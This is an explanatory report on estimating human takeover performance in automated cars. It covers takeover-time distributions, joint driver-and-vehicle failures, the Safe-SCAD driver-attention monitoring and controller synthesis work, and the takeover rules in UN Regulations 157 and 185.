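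If trust can change this much in 90 minutes, a fixed multiplier for it would soon be wrong. The paper does not show whether the less trusting drivers took over better. The researchers recorded reaction times and crashes but left analyzing them, and completing the network, for later work. UC Davis MoSAIC's *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a 2025 page about the project, likewise lists predicting collisions and near misses as future work. So far, the group has given developers a good list of factors to consider, but no failure rate for a safety case.

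### Takeover time as a random variable

The alternative is to treat takeover time as varying randomly between takeovers, and count a failure whenever it exceeds the time budget. Nuclear analysts do something similar. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, publishes data on how much task completion times vary, although it has analysed only a small part of what it has collected.

The calculation needs a shape for the distribution. A common choice for times is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It has no negative values and a long tail of slow responses, which suits takeovers, but the choice is still an assumption. The chance of missing the budget is then:

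P(takeover time > budget) = 1 − Φ(ln(budget ÷ median) ÷ σ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For example, if the median is 3 seconds, σ is 0.6 and the budget is 10 seconds, the logarithm of 10 ÷ 3 is 1.204, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.01. Drivers would miss the budget about 2.2% of the time, which is the share of the bell curve above 2.01.

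Raising σ to 0.8 leaves the median at 3 seconds but triples the failure rate:

| | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 3.6 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Takeovers that miss a 10-second budget | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Takeovers that last more than 8 seconds | 5.1% | 11% |
| Budget that only 1 takeover in 1,000 would miss | 19 seconds | 36 seconds |

The 8-second row applies to the motorway car, whose driver needs the other 4 of the 12 seconds to change lanes.

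Experiments of the usual size are too small to show which column is right. If a study of 60 drivers measured a σ of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.85, so both columns would be consistent with the data. The average takeover times in the two columns differ by only half a second, but the time budget needed for a 1-in-1,000 failure rate almost doubles.

A longer budget also changes how drivers behave. Liang and colleagues warn in their review that too long a budget can make drivers less alert, and in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers used some of any extra time they were given. With σ at 0.6, extending the budget from 10 to 15 seconds would cut failures from 2.2% to 0.4% if the median takeover time stayed at 3 seconds. If the longer budget raised the median to 4 seconds, failures would fall only to 1.4%. Developers therefore need takeover times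 measured with the budget they intend to use.

The lognormal also assumes that every driver eventually responds. With a 30-second budget and a σ of 0.6, it predicts 6 failures in 100,000. If 1 driver in 100 is asleep or ill and never responds, the true rate is slightly over 1 in 100, and extra seconds will barely reduce it. An analyst should estimate the chance of no response separately and add it to the chance of a late response.

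### When the driver and the car fail together

A missed takeover causes harm only if the minimum risk manoeuvre also fails. *Towards probabilistic analysis of human system integration*, a paper on driver takeovers, therefore proposes analysing equipment reliability and human performance together.

Suppose a car issues one takeover request every 50 hours and drivers miss 2.2% of them. That makes about 4.4 missed takeovers in 10,000 hours. If the minimum risk manoeuvre fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the driver, both the driver and the manoeuvre would fail on the same request about 4.4 times in 10 million hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving itself for 300 hours a year, would have about 13 such events annually.

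The driver's failures and the manoeuvre's failures are probably not independent, because fog or heavy rain can hinder both the driver and the car's sensors. If the manoeuvre fails one time in ten in the conditions that cause the driver to fail, the rate of both failing together is 100 times higher, at 4.5 in 100,000 hours. The fleet would then have over 1,300 of these double failures a year.

That result is a reason to recheck the 1-in-1,000 figure. With no driver, one request every 50 hours and one failed manoeuvre in every 1,000 would produce 2 events in 100,000 hours. The driver and the manoeuvre cannot both fail more often than the manoeuvre would fail if it were used for every request. The 1-in-1,000 figure must therefore come from easier conditions than those on the road, such as a dry test track. A safety case needs the manoeuvre's failure rate in situations where drivers do not take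 over, because the car relies on the manoeuvre only then.

Even correct averages can mislead. In the next example, also invented, the two failures are independent within each kind of weather:

| | Fog (5% of requests) | Clear weather (95%) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver misses the budget | 20% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Manoeuvre fails | 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Both fail | 2% | 0.0013% | 0.10% |

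Multiplying the two average failure rates gives 0.013%, but both fail in 0.10% of cases, more than seven times as often. Nearly all the joint failures occur in fog. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating the risk for each set of conditions before combining the results.

HFIDTC notes that HEART has no way to represent dependence. An older nuclear method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. For a task that would fail once in 1,000 times by itself, low dependence on an earlier failure raises the figure to about 5%, moderate dependence to 14% and high dependence to 50%. The one-in-ten figure above would fall between low and moderate. THERP's levels describe one human error leading to another, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a car fails to stop in fog, but they do show that nuclear analysts class even a fiftyfold increase as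 low dependence.

A whole fleet can also fail at once. Koopman and the law professor William Widen warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, 2024) that a bad software update, a power cut affecting traffic signals or an overloaded mobile network could affect hundreds of cars at once. Forecasts that treat failures as random and independent would be invalid in such cases. If those cars all request takeovers on the same congested streets, each driver faces a harder task than in any single-car trial.

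### Models that stand in for the operator

Engineers also build models of people so that they can examine more situations than they could ever test. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, review these models with future aircraft in mind, including airliners with a single pilot. They distinguish three kinds:

- Descriptive models explain behaviour in words, without numerical predictions.
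- Computational models run as simulations and predict, for example, how long a pilot will take to respond.
- Formal models are mathematical descriptions from which software can prove that a property holds in every situation the model covers.

Many computational models include well-tested laws about small parts of a task. Under Fitts's law, the time a person needs to point at a target increases with the logarithm of the ratio of its distance to its width, so a small, distant button takes longer to press. Multiple resource theory holds that people have separate capacities for seeing, hearing and touch, which fits the finding that drivers who are reading respond sooner to a sound than to a light. Cognitive architectures combine many such ideas in one program that simulates a person perceiving, thinking and acting.

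Hidden states are harder to model. Wang and Pinto list workload, trust, situation awareness, boredom, complacency and vigilance, none of which can be measured directly. Workload also has no agreed formal definition. Some models represent attention as a Markov chain, in which the driver moves between states such as attentive and distracted.

Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, show how formal checking can help when knowledge of the person is incomplete. They modelled a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control whose drivers grow tired. Published studies gave them reaction times and some effects of fatigue, but nobody had measured how fatigue and difficult terrain combine. They therefore wrote several candidate formulas for the combined effect and tested them all with a model checker, a program that searches a model's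 possible behaviours for a violation. If the vehicles keep a safe distance under every formula, the analysis does not need to establish which one is correct.

This proof holds only for the formulas Shaikh and Krishnan wrote and the number of steps the program explored. They also did not validate their driver model, and suggest viewing it as a record of the assumptions the safety argument makes about people. Such a record is useful in itself. A model checker could find awkward timings in the motorway example, such as the automatic stop interrupting a late lane change. It would show that this can happen, but somebody would still have to estimate how often.

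### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics can fairly call many of these probabilities spurious. The HEART estimate for one takeover ranged from 0.01% to 45%, depending on how the analyst read the task list. The figure of 4.5 joint failures in 10 million hours is given to two significant digits, but it depends on the shape of a distribution's tail, which nobody has measured, and on an independence assumption that is probably false. A reader may mistake such a number for a measurement, and a developer under pressure can adjust a proportion until the total meets the target. Better data would partly answer this complaint, which is narrower than the objection that people are not components at all.

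Defenders of human error probabilities reply that leaving one out of a safety case still amounts to assuming a value. Wang and Pinto observe that safety analysts have traditionally included the operator only as a mitigation for hazards. An analysis with no entry for operator failure in effect sets the probability of that failure to zero. Uber relied on its operator in this way in Tempe. A written probability would have given reviewers something to check against the cabin videos.

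A developer could also take no credit for the driver, which means setting the driver's probability of failure to 1. This is defensible if the car can stop safely often enough by itself. A Level 3 car usually can't do that everywhere, so its developer has to claim a probability between 0 and 1.

The reply is persuasive, but it supports a range better than a single figure. If σ is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the minimum risk manoeuvre fails between 0.1% and 10% of the time when the driver does not respond, the illustrative car has between 4.5 and 1,300 joint failures per 10 million hours. The developer does not need a more exact figure if the car is acceptably safe even at the highest rate, but if it is acceptable only at the lower end of the range, the safety case depends on values that nobody has established.

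Uncertainty about dependence changes the result by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 3 for uncertainty about σ. On these figures, the developer would learn more from testing the automatic stop in fog, heavy rain and dense traffic than from timing another 60 drivers in a simulator.

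## Can a driver's readiness be modelled and maintained?

A 2.2% chance of a missed takeover is an average over drivers who are reading, dozing or looking at the road. A car that observes its own driver could estimate how that driver would respond to a takeover request now, and issue an alert if the predicted response was poor, long before any roadworks came into range.

Safe-SCAD (safety of shared control in autonomous driving) aimed to build such a system and prove that it keeps risk within a limit. AAIP funded the project, which brought together Lu Feng at the University of Virginia, Corina Păsăreanu at Carnegie Mellon University and Radu Calinescu at the University of York. It is a good case study because the researchers published most of the steps between the sensor data and the mathematical guarantee.

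Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, describe a control loop. Sensors monitor the driver and the car, and a neural network predicts how the driver would take over. Software uses the prediction to rate the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a controller decides which alerts to switch on and whether to slow the car. The design is intended for a Level 3 lane-keeping system that meets UN rules and can stop by itself, so the main benefit of the alerts would be fewer stops in motorway lanes.

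### Predicting a takeover before the request

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's predictor, a network that uses data from the 10 seconds before a possible takeover request. Eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks and for how long. A wearable sensor records heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when stress makes people sweat. The network also receives the driver's current task, the car's speed, steering and lane position, the distance to the hazard, and the driver's answers to questionnaires about workload and stress.

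To train the network, the researchers recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 through their university and kept the data from 17. The volunteers sat at a 30-inch monitor with a steering wheel and pedals. During automated driving they talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or did arithmetic. Each person completed three drives with 15 events in each: six correct warnings of an obstacle, six false alarms and three real obstacles that the car failed to warn about. Volunteers took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel and rated their workload after each drive.

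DeepTake makes three predictions, and the researchers compared it with six other machine-learning methods on each:

| Prediction | Classes | Accuracy | F1 score | Best rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Responds before the incident, or does not | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 seconds; 2.6 to 6.1; over 6.1 | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| Quality | Stays in the blocked lane; moves over about one lane; swerves too far | 83% | 78% | 82% |

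The F1 score combines how often a prediction of a given class is right with what share of the real cases in that class the network finds. Earlier predictors of takeover time or quality had accuracies of 61% to 79%, so DeepTake was clearly better at predicting takeover time but only one percentage point better at predicting quality.

DeepTake's time classes are too broad for some decisions. The driver of the motorway car has to take over within 8 seconds to leave room for the lane change, but the slowest class would include both a driver who takes 7 seconds and avoids the roadworks and one who takes 12 and hits them. When the researchers divided the times into five classes, average accuracy fell to 77%, and the slowest class still began at 6.1 seconds, so both drivers would still be in it.

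### Two million observations, 765 takeovers

Pakdamanian and colleagues trained and tested DeepTake on about two million observations, which came from 765 events, 45 for each of 17 people. The sampling rate accounts for most of the total, since each event supplied 10 seconds of data at 256 readings a second, or 2,560 observations.

The researchers set aside 15% of their data for the final test, which would be about 115 events. An accuracy of 93% on 115 independent cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 96%. Events involving the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers kept each person's data together during cross-validation, which prevents the network from scoring well by recognising people it has already seen. But data from 17 people is not enough to establish how the network would perform on other drivers, such as a 60-year-old with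 glasses.

The researchers also told the volunteers that they were responsible for safety in either mode and had to stay attentive, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty than a Level 3 user's. Each session had 45 events in about an hour, so none can have surprised them much. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple simulator may have affected how people behaved, and want to test the system on real roads and without the questionnaires.

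Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a predictor makes. Suppose drivers fail to respond to 20 requests in 1,000. A program that always predicts a response is 98% accurate but never identifies a driver who will not respond. For a safety case, the useful figure is the share of unready drivers whom the system identifies, with a confidence interval based on the number of different drivers.

### Which predictions to trust

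In the project's next step, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues used two checks to distinguish reliable predictions from doubtful ones while the car is driving (*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, 2024).

The first check is a confidence threshold. A neural network gives each class a score that looks like a probability, but raw scores are often too high. Calibration rescales them so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A prediction passes if its top score is at least 0.8. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds on a laptop.

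The second check, for robustness, passes if no small change to the input, such as sensor noise, could change the predicted class. Software proves this mathematically for each input instead of trying a sample of changes. Both checks together take about 110 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a system that assesses a driver every few seconds.

A prediction can pass both checks and still be wrong. If the training data included no drivers who stare at the road while thinking about something else, the network may confidently and robustly rate such a driver as attentive. The checks are useful because predictions that pass are right more often. In the 2024 article's other application, a warehouse robot, the network correctly recognised that the robot was not on a collision course in 95% of cases that passed the confidence check and 50% of those that failed it. In the driver application, well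 over half of the test data passed the confidence check and slightly under half passed the robustness check.

In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, the controller is meant to act confidently on trustworthy predictions and conservatively on the others. To do that well, it needs to account for how often each kind is wrong.

### The driver as a Markov chain

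The method for building such a controller is called DeepDECS, short for "deep-learning aware discrete-event controller synthesis". It models the driver and the alerts as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

In the model, the driver is attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The car has a visual, an acoustic and a haptic alert (one the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat). Each can be on or off, so there are eight combinations. In each round, the alerts take effect, the driver's level of attention may change, the network classifies the driver, and the controller chooses the alerts for the next round.

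Each state has a risk score and a nuisance score. Without the nuisance score, the best controller would leave every alert on. Nuisance can also become a safety problem, since people ignore or disable systems that bother them for no reason. If the car checks the driver every 4 seconds, a 45-minute trip has 675 checks. A network that misjudged an attentive driver in 7% of those checks would produce about 47 needless alerts, slightly more than one a minute.

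### How the network's mistakes enter the model

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a classifier puts cases of each true class into each predicted class. DeepDECS makes a separate matrix for each combination of check results. Here is an invented example for 1,000 test cases in which the driver really was inattentive, using only the confidence check:

| Network's prediction | Passes the check | Fails the check |
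|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 600 | 200 |
| Semi-attentive | 20 | 100 |
| Attentive | 10 | 70 |

Dividing each number by 1,000 turns the table into probabilities. When the driver is inattentive, there is a 1% chance of a confident "attentive" and a 7% chance of a doubtful one. A controller that ignores the check gives no alert in either case, so it misses 8% of inattentive drivers. A controller that also issues an alert after a doubtful "attentive" misses only 1%, but it disturbs some drivers who are attentive.

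In the model, the driver's behaviour and the network's mistakes combine by multiplication:

P(new level and prediction) = P(new level) × P(prediction, given the new level)

The second factor includes the check result. If a driver has a 0.2% chance of becoming inattentive in the next round, and the network confidently reports an inattentive driver as "attentive" 1% of the time, the chance of both happening is 0.002 × 0.01, or 1 in 50,000. The controller can use only the prediction and the check results, because a real car cannot observe the driver's true attention level. The model still tracks that level because it determines the risk.

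Anyone applying the method should use the formula in the 2024 article rather than its worked example. The formula divides by all test cases of the same true class, so the probabilities for that class add up to 1, whereas the example divides separately by the cases that passed and those that failed, so its probabilities add up to 2.

### Finding a controller within the limits

A controller in this model is a list of responses, one for each prediction and combination of check results. With three levels and two checks, the list has up to 12 entries. Each entry can be any of eight alert combinations, so there are up to 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible controllers. Calinescu and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. For each candidate, a probabilistic model checker calculated the expected risk and nuisance over a 45-minute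 trip.

The researchers required an expected risk of no more than 100 and an expected nuisance of no more than 6,000. Among the controllers that met both limits, they kept those that no other candidate beat on one score without doing worse on the other. A manufacturer could then choose between lower nuisance and lower risk. The search took five hours on five processors, and a developer has to run it only once per design.

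For comparison, the researchers also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. None of these met both limits, and their real scores in the model differed from the predicted ones. This is good evidence that the calculation needs to include the network's errors. The checks also made a large difference. An earlier version of the article, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), reports how far each set of controllers fell short of what a perfect classifier would allow. The average gap was 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both.

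The 2024 article also proves that adding another check can never make the best controller worse. A useless check does no harm because the controller can ignore it, and a check that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The proof assumes that the error probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimated from a limited test set. Each new check splits the test cases into twice as many groups, so the estimate for each group becomes less certain.

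### What a risk score of 100 allows

Suppose that, in such a model, the car checks the driver every 4 seconds and an attentive driver has a 0.99775 chance of still being attentive at the next check. The chance of a lapse is then 0.00225 per check, so the average time before a lapse is 1 ÷ 0.00225, or 444 checks, which is just under 30 minutes. Half of drivers would have a lapse within about 21 minutes, and only 22% would complete a 45-minute trip without one.

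Suppose also that, with all three alerts on, an inattentive driver has a 0.809 chance of remaining inattentive at the next check. After three checks, or 12 seconds, the chance is 0.809³, or about 53%. The motorway car's time budget is also 12 seconds, so if the alerts began only with the takeover request, more than half of inattentive drivers would still be inattentive on reaching the roadworks. This is the best argument for a system like Safe-SCAD, which tries to restore attention before the driver has to take over.

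The risk limit is harder to interpret because a score has no natural unit. If each check with an inattentive driver adds 4 points, and nothing else adds any, a limit of 100 allows 25 such checks, or 100 seconds per trip. That is 3.7% of the trip's 675 checks, so the driver would be inattentive for about one in 27 takeover requests made at random moments. Some of those drivers would still respond in time, and the car could stop for others, but "within the risk limit" in a safety case can mean this much inattention.

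The limit also applies to the expected score, an average over many trips. A system would meet it if nine trips in ten had no inattention and the tenth had 1,000 seconds (almost 17 minutes). A safety case should therefore also limit the chance of a long lapse. The logic that DeepDECS uses to state requirements can express such a limit. The warehouse robot, for example, must have at least a 90% chance of finishing its journey without a collision.

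### Where the driver's probabilities come from

Both results depend on how quickly drivers lose and regain attention. In their 2021 paper, Calinescu and colleagues describe these rates as much harder to determine than the controller's timing, which engineers can find by analysing its code. The rates depend on the driver's level of attention, the active alerts and, in that version, the car's speed. The researchers suggest estimating them from published studies, experiments with drivers, and recordings from cars in service. They also note that existing experiments contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

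The 2024 article gives no source for the probabilities of drivers changing level. It says that the data for training and testing the network came from the DeepTake study, and refers readers to an online repository for the model itself. The DeepTake study could not easily have supplied the probabilities, because it recorded how people responded to particular events and did not follow how their attention changed over a long, quiet drive.

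The model could need up to 48 separate probabilities. For each of the 24 combinations of driver level and active alerts, somebody has to estimate the chances of two of the three possible next levels, which together determine the chance of the third. Some of these probabilities are for rare situations, such as a semi-attentive driver with only the haptic alert on.

The University of York's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report* describes tests of the project's prototype in a driving simulator at the University of Virginia. The main results listed in York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* are a proof of concept and a set of verification methods. They do not include a measured improvement in reaction time or workload. The 2024 article's evaluation of the driver controller consists of calculations within the Markov model.

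For each warehouse robot controller, the 2022 version of the article compares the model's predictions with 100 simulated journeys at each of three lengths. The differences shrank as the journeys grew longer. Neither version has a similar comparison for drivers, which would need a group with the alerts and a group without, drives long enough for attention to lapse naturally, and so few takeover requests that people stopped expecting them.

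### Drivers who remember the last hour

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. If an attentive driver has a 0.99775 chance of staying attentive at each check, the chance of a lapse in the next five minutes is about 16%, whether the trip began a moment ago or 40 minutes ago. A real driver who has watched an empty motorway for 40 minutes is probably more likely to lose concentration than one who has just set off.

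Similarly, in the model, the tenth vibration of the seat works as well as the first, although people get used to repeated signals, particularly when many are unnecessary. The model also averages out differences between drivers. With the figures above, about 4% of inattentive drivers are still inattentive after a minute of continuous alerts, but if one in ten is asleep and does not wake, the true share is at least 10%.

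Engineers can give a Markov chain a memory by adding states, such as "attentive but tired" or "has already had five alerts". The mathematics still works, though the search for a controller takes longer. The main difficulty is data, because dividing each level into "fresh" and "tired" would at least double the number of probabilities to estimate, and there is little evidence for the existing ones.

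The 2021 paper proposes personalised controllers as another solution. A car could record how quickly its usual driver loses attention and update the model to match. This might work well for a commuter, but the car would need cautious defaults for somebody who has borrowed it.

### Mistakes that repeat

The model also treats the network's mistakes at successive checks as independent. If the network misses an inattentive driver at 8% of checks, the modelled chance of three misses in a row is 0.08³, or about 1 in 2,000. But the usual causes of a mistake, such as sunglasses or an unusual posture, last much longer than 4 seconds. In the Philadelphia crash, another check a moment later would probably also have missed the phone in the driver's line of sight.

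A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. It has only two levels, attentive and inattentive, and uses the same probabilities and risk points as above. All three alerts come on whenever the network detects inattention, and inattentive drivers do not recover without them.

| How the network fails | Expected risk per 45-minute trip |
|---|---|
| It never fails | 31 |
| It misses inattention at a random 5% of checks | 33 |
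| It always misses inattention in 5% of drivers | 95 |

The network misses 5% in both of the lower rows, and an ordinary confusion matrix built from a representative sample would look the same for both. Random misses hardly affect the score because the next check usually corrects them, but when the misses always involve the same people, those drivers are inattentive for an average of 22 minutes per trip and get no alert.

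The expected risk is still below 100, so this system would meet the limit while protecting 95% of drivers well and the rest hardly at all. A developer can look for this problem by reporting the network's results for each person separately and measuring how long its mistakes last. But with 17 people in the data, a group that makes up 5% of drivers has a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of being absent.

### Test data from the right people

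Calinescu and colleagues identify a key limitation of DeepDECS: its guarantee holds only if the test data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Their example is an outdoor camera system trained in summer and used in winter, after snow has changed the landscape. If the data are unrepresentative, the controller may break its limits even when the software has no fault.

A driver monitor's operating conditions include the drivers. The method's error probabilities are conditional on the driver's true level, so they remain valid if inattention is more common on the road than in the laboratory. But they stop being valid if inattention looks different on the road, for example because real owners are drowsy while the volunteers were absorbed in a tablet. Studies can use broader samples. Lacuna Agency's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, for example, describes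 a British simulator study of takeovers with 97 people chosen to represent the general driving population.

The network's definition of "attentive" may also differ from what a safety case needs. Takeovers in the training data are sorted by how quickly people pressed two buttons and how far they steered, so attentiveness here is a prediction about behaviour. A predictor of response time alone would have missed the difference in crash rates that Zeeb and colleagues found between drivers who reached for the wheel about equally fast.

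Later research addresses changing conditions, but for machines rather than drivers. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives each environmental condition its own model of perception errors, which feeds into a Markov chain. A driver monitor could likewise use separate error rates for night driving or for people who wear sunglasses. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) presents a version of DeepDECS that builds a new controller while the system is running, after its neural network is updated. In a car, this would raise the question of who checks the new probabilities before each new controller takes effect.

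### If the car can always stop

In 2021, Calinescu and colleagues argued that DeepTake was accurate enough for their purpose because the lane-keeping system can keep the car safe at all times, if necessary by stopping. This is reasonable, but it reduces what the driver model contributes to the safety case. If the car can always stop safely, the claim that it is safe depends on that ability, and the driver model instead supports the claim that stops will be rare.

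The model becomes essential to safety if the stop is sometimes dangerous or impossible. A 7% error rate that was acceptable when the model's purpose was to reduce inconvenience may then be far too high. The 2021 paper describes stopping in a motorway lane as a last resort, and its model gives the manoeuvre a risk score above zero. The researchers also hoped to extend the approach to Level 2 cars and to professional test drivers. In both cases the system relies on the person to intervene immediately, so the argument from a safe stop would not apply.

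A developer should therefore decide which of the two claims the driver monitor supports before setting its accuracy target. If it supports both, the higher target applies.

### From the model to real drivers

Given its probabilities and scores, the model checker's result is as reliable as any other calculation: the expected risk over a 45-minute trip is below 100. That is valuable because nobody could work out by hand how 12 alert rules interact with an imperfect classifier over hundreds of checks. In a safety case, however, it supports only the first of these claims:

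| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| In the model, the controller keeps expected risk below 100. | The model checker's result |
| The network makes mistakes as often, and as independently, with customers as in the model. | Results for many different people, including how long mistakes last |
| Drivers lose and regain attention at the rates in the model. | Long drives with and without alerts |
| A driver whom the system rates as attentive can take over safely. | Takeover trials that measure the driving afterwards |
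| A risk score of 100 corresponds to an acceptable chance of harm. | A link between the score and actual failed takeovers |

The third claim deserves early attention because modest errors in the rates can reverse the result. In the simplified model with a perfect classifier, the expected risk is 31. If attention lapses after an average of 15 minutes instead of 30, the risk rises to about 62. If the alerts are also half as effective, so that a driver has a 9.6% chance of recovering at each check instead of 19.1%, the risk reaches about 120 and exceeds the limit.

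Calinescu and colleagues planned to look for controllers that tolerate such variation in drivers. That would help where a controller has alerts it is not already using. In the simplified model every alert is already on, so no choice of alerts could bring the score back below 100. The developer would have to find more effective alerts, or have the car slow down or stop when the driver remains inattentive.

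## What must happen when the person does not respond?

If no alert restores the driver's attention, UN rules for Level 3 cars specify how long the car must wait and what it must do next. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

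GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a log of changes to the regulation, summarises four later supplements on subjects such as data recording and lane changes by heavy vehicles. None of the summaries mentions handover times. Another supplement, on approval procedures and safety management, goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

### When the car must issue a request

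For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody takes over. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must request one as soon as it detects the problem. It must also request a takeover if the driver unfastens the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second, or deliberately presses a pedal or switches on the indicator.

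The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, and should then brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. These two figures determine the least notice a driver can get of a planned event, if the car holds its speed while it waits:

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance needed to stop | Least notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 12.1 seconds |
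| 108 km/h | 300 m | 113 m | 13.8 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 14.5 seconds |

The motorway car from earlier detects its roadworks only 360 metres ahead. If it waits 10 seconds at full speed, it has 60 metres left and needs 113 to stop. But the regulation lets the car slow down during the wait. Slowing at 1 metre per second squared would bring it to 20 metres a second after 250 metres, and it could then stop with 60 metres to spare. Slowing down also helps a driver who does respond, because the car would take 15.5 seconds to reach the roadworks instead of 12 if it held the lower speed after the wait.

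If the car does not slow down early, it must still stop for a blocked lane, and it may brake as hard as necessary to avoid a collision. A developer who relies on this late braking is accepting an emergency stop in place of a gentle one.

### A driver who falls asleep

The car must keep checking that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls. If it doesn't detect two, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

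The timeline below follows a driver who falls asleep at 108 km/h. It assumes the slowest detection the regulation permits and the earliest ordinary stop.

| Seconds from the request | What happens | Distance since the driver fell asleep |
|---|---|---|
| −45 | The driver shows the last signs of being available | 0 m |
| −15 | The car judges the driver unavailable and issues a warning | 900 m |
| 0 | Takeover request, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration; the car's screens stop showing films or e-mail | 1,350 m |
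| 4 | The car has escalated the warning, which now includes something the driver can feel | 1,470 m |
| 10 | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre; hazard lights come on | 1,650 m |
| 13 | Usual earliest start of a lane change, for example towards the hard shoulder | 1,722 m |
| 17.5 | Earliest standstill, if the car brakes steadily in its own lane | 1,763 m |

The driver could therefore be asleep for just over a minute before the car stops. For most of that time the car is driving normally within its ODD, so the delay is not dangerous in itself. It matters if roadworks appear in the first 45 seconds, because the takeover request then goes to a driver who cannot respond but whom the car may still classify as available.

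The clause on the minimum risk manoeuvre sets the earliest time the manoeuvre may start, but not the latest. After a severe failure, the car can start it immediately, without giving the driver the 10 seconds. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot switch the automation back on until the next time the car starts up.

In Kuehn's simulator study, most of the distracted drivers had switched off the automation within ten seconds, but some had yet to check a mirror and the speedometer. The regulation separately requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, so a developer cannot rely on the 10-second minimum alone as evidence that drivers are ready.

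### Checks on the driver who takes over

During a takeover request, gripping the steering wheel ends the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or at the mirrors, or if their head movements are directed mainly at the driving task. Manufacturers must justify how they confirm this, but the regulation does not set a duration, so they still have to choose the "x" seconds in Monkhouse's requirement.

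This check would catch a driver who reaches for the wheel while still reading, but it might miss one who looks at the road without understanding the traffic. A driver can also bypass it by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, which could be a sensible response to danger or a frightened reaction to the alarm. The regulation provides some protection afterwards, because switching off the lane keeping system must not switch off automatic emergency braking.

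### What the manufacturer must show

The manufacturer must give the approval authority a safety concept and a hazard analysis to support it. The manufacturer must also list the situations that lead to a takeover request, explain how the car detects whether the driver is available, and address foreseeable misuse and misunderstanding. Finally, it must show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

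The authority checks only selected hazards and orders tests on a track and on the road. The list of suitable validation methods includes trials "with real end users", simulation, and road testing by the manufacturer. These provisions set no minimum success rate for takeovers. A manufacturer could therefore have strong evidence that the car detects a closed eye or an empty seat, but much weaker evidence about how people drive after taking over.

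### The next UN regulation

A broader regulation, No. 185, will cover automated driving systems in general if it takes effect. The UN forum for vehicle rules approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but it was not yet in force in early December. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties to the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

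AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a vehicle cybersecurity company, distinguishes automated features that need a "fallback user", who can take over on request, from those that do not. If a feature needs a fallback user, the car must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

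Proposals from autumn 2026 suggest that the new text is less explicit than this. In several of them, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, ask for escalating warnings and a clear duty to fall back when the transition time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulation 157 already has similar provisions. The proposers also note that the new text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, so takeover time has no fixed starting point.

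The new rules make safety cases more important. In GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March 2026 session, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This lets developers argue from whatever evidence suits their design, but it also leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

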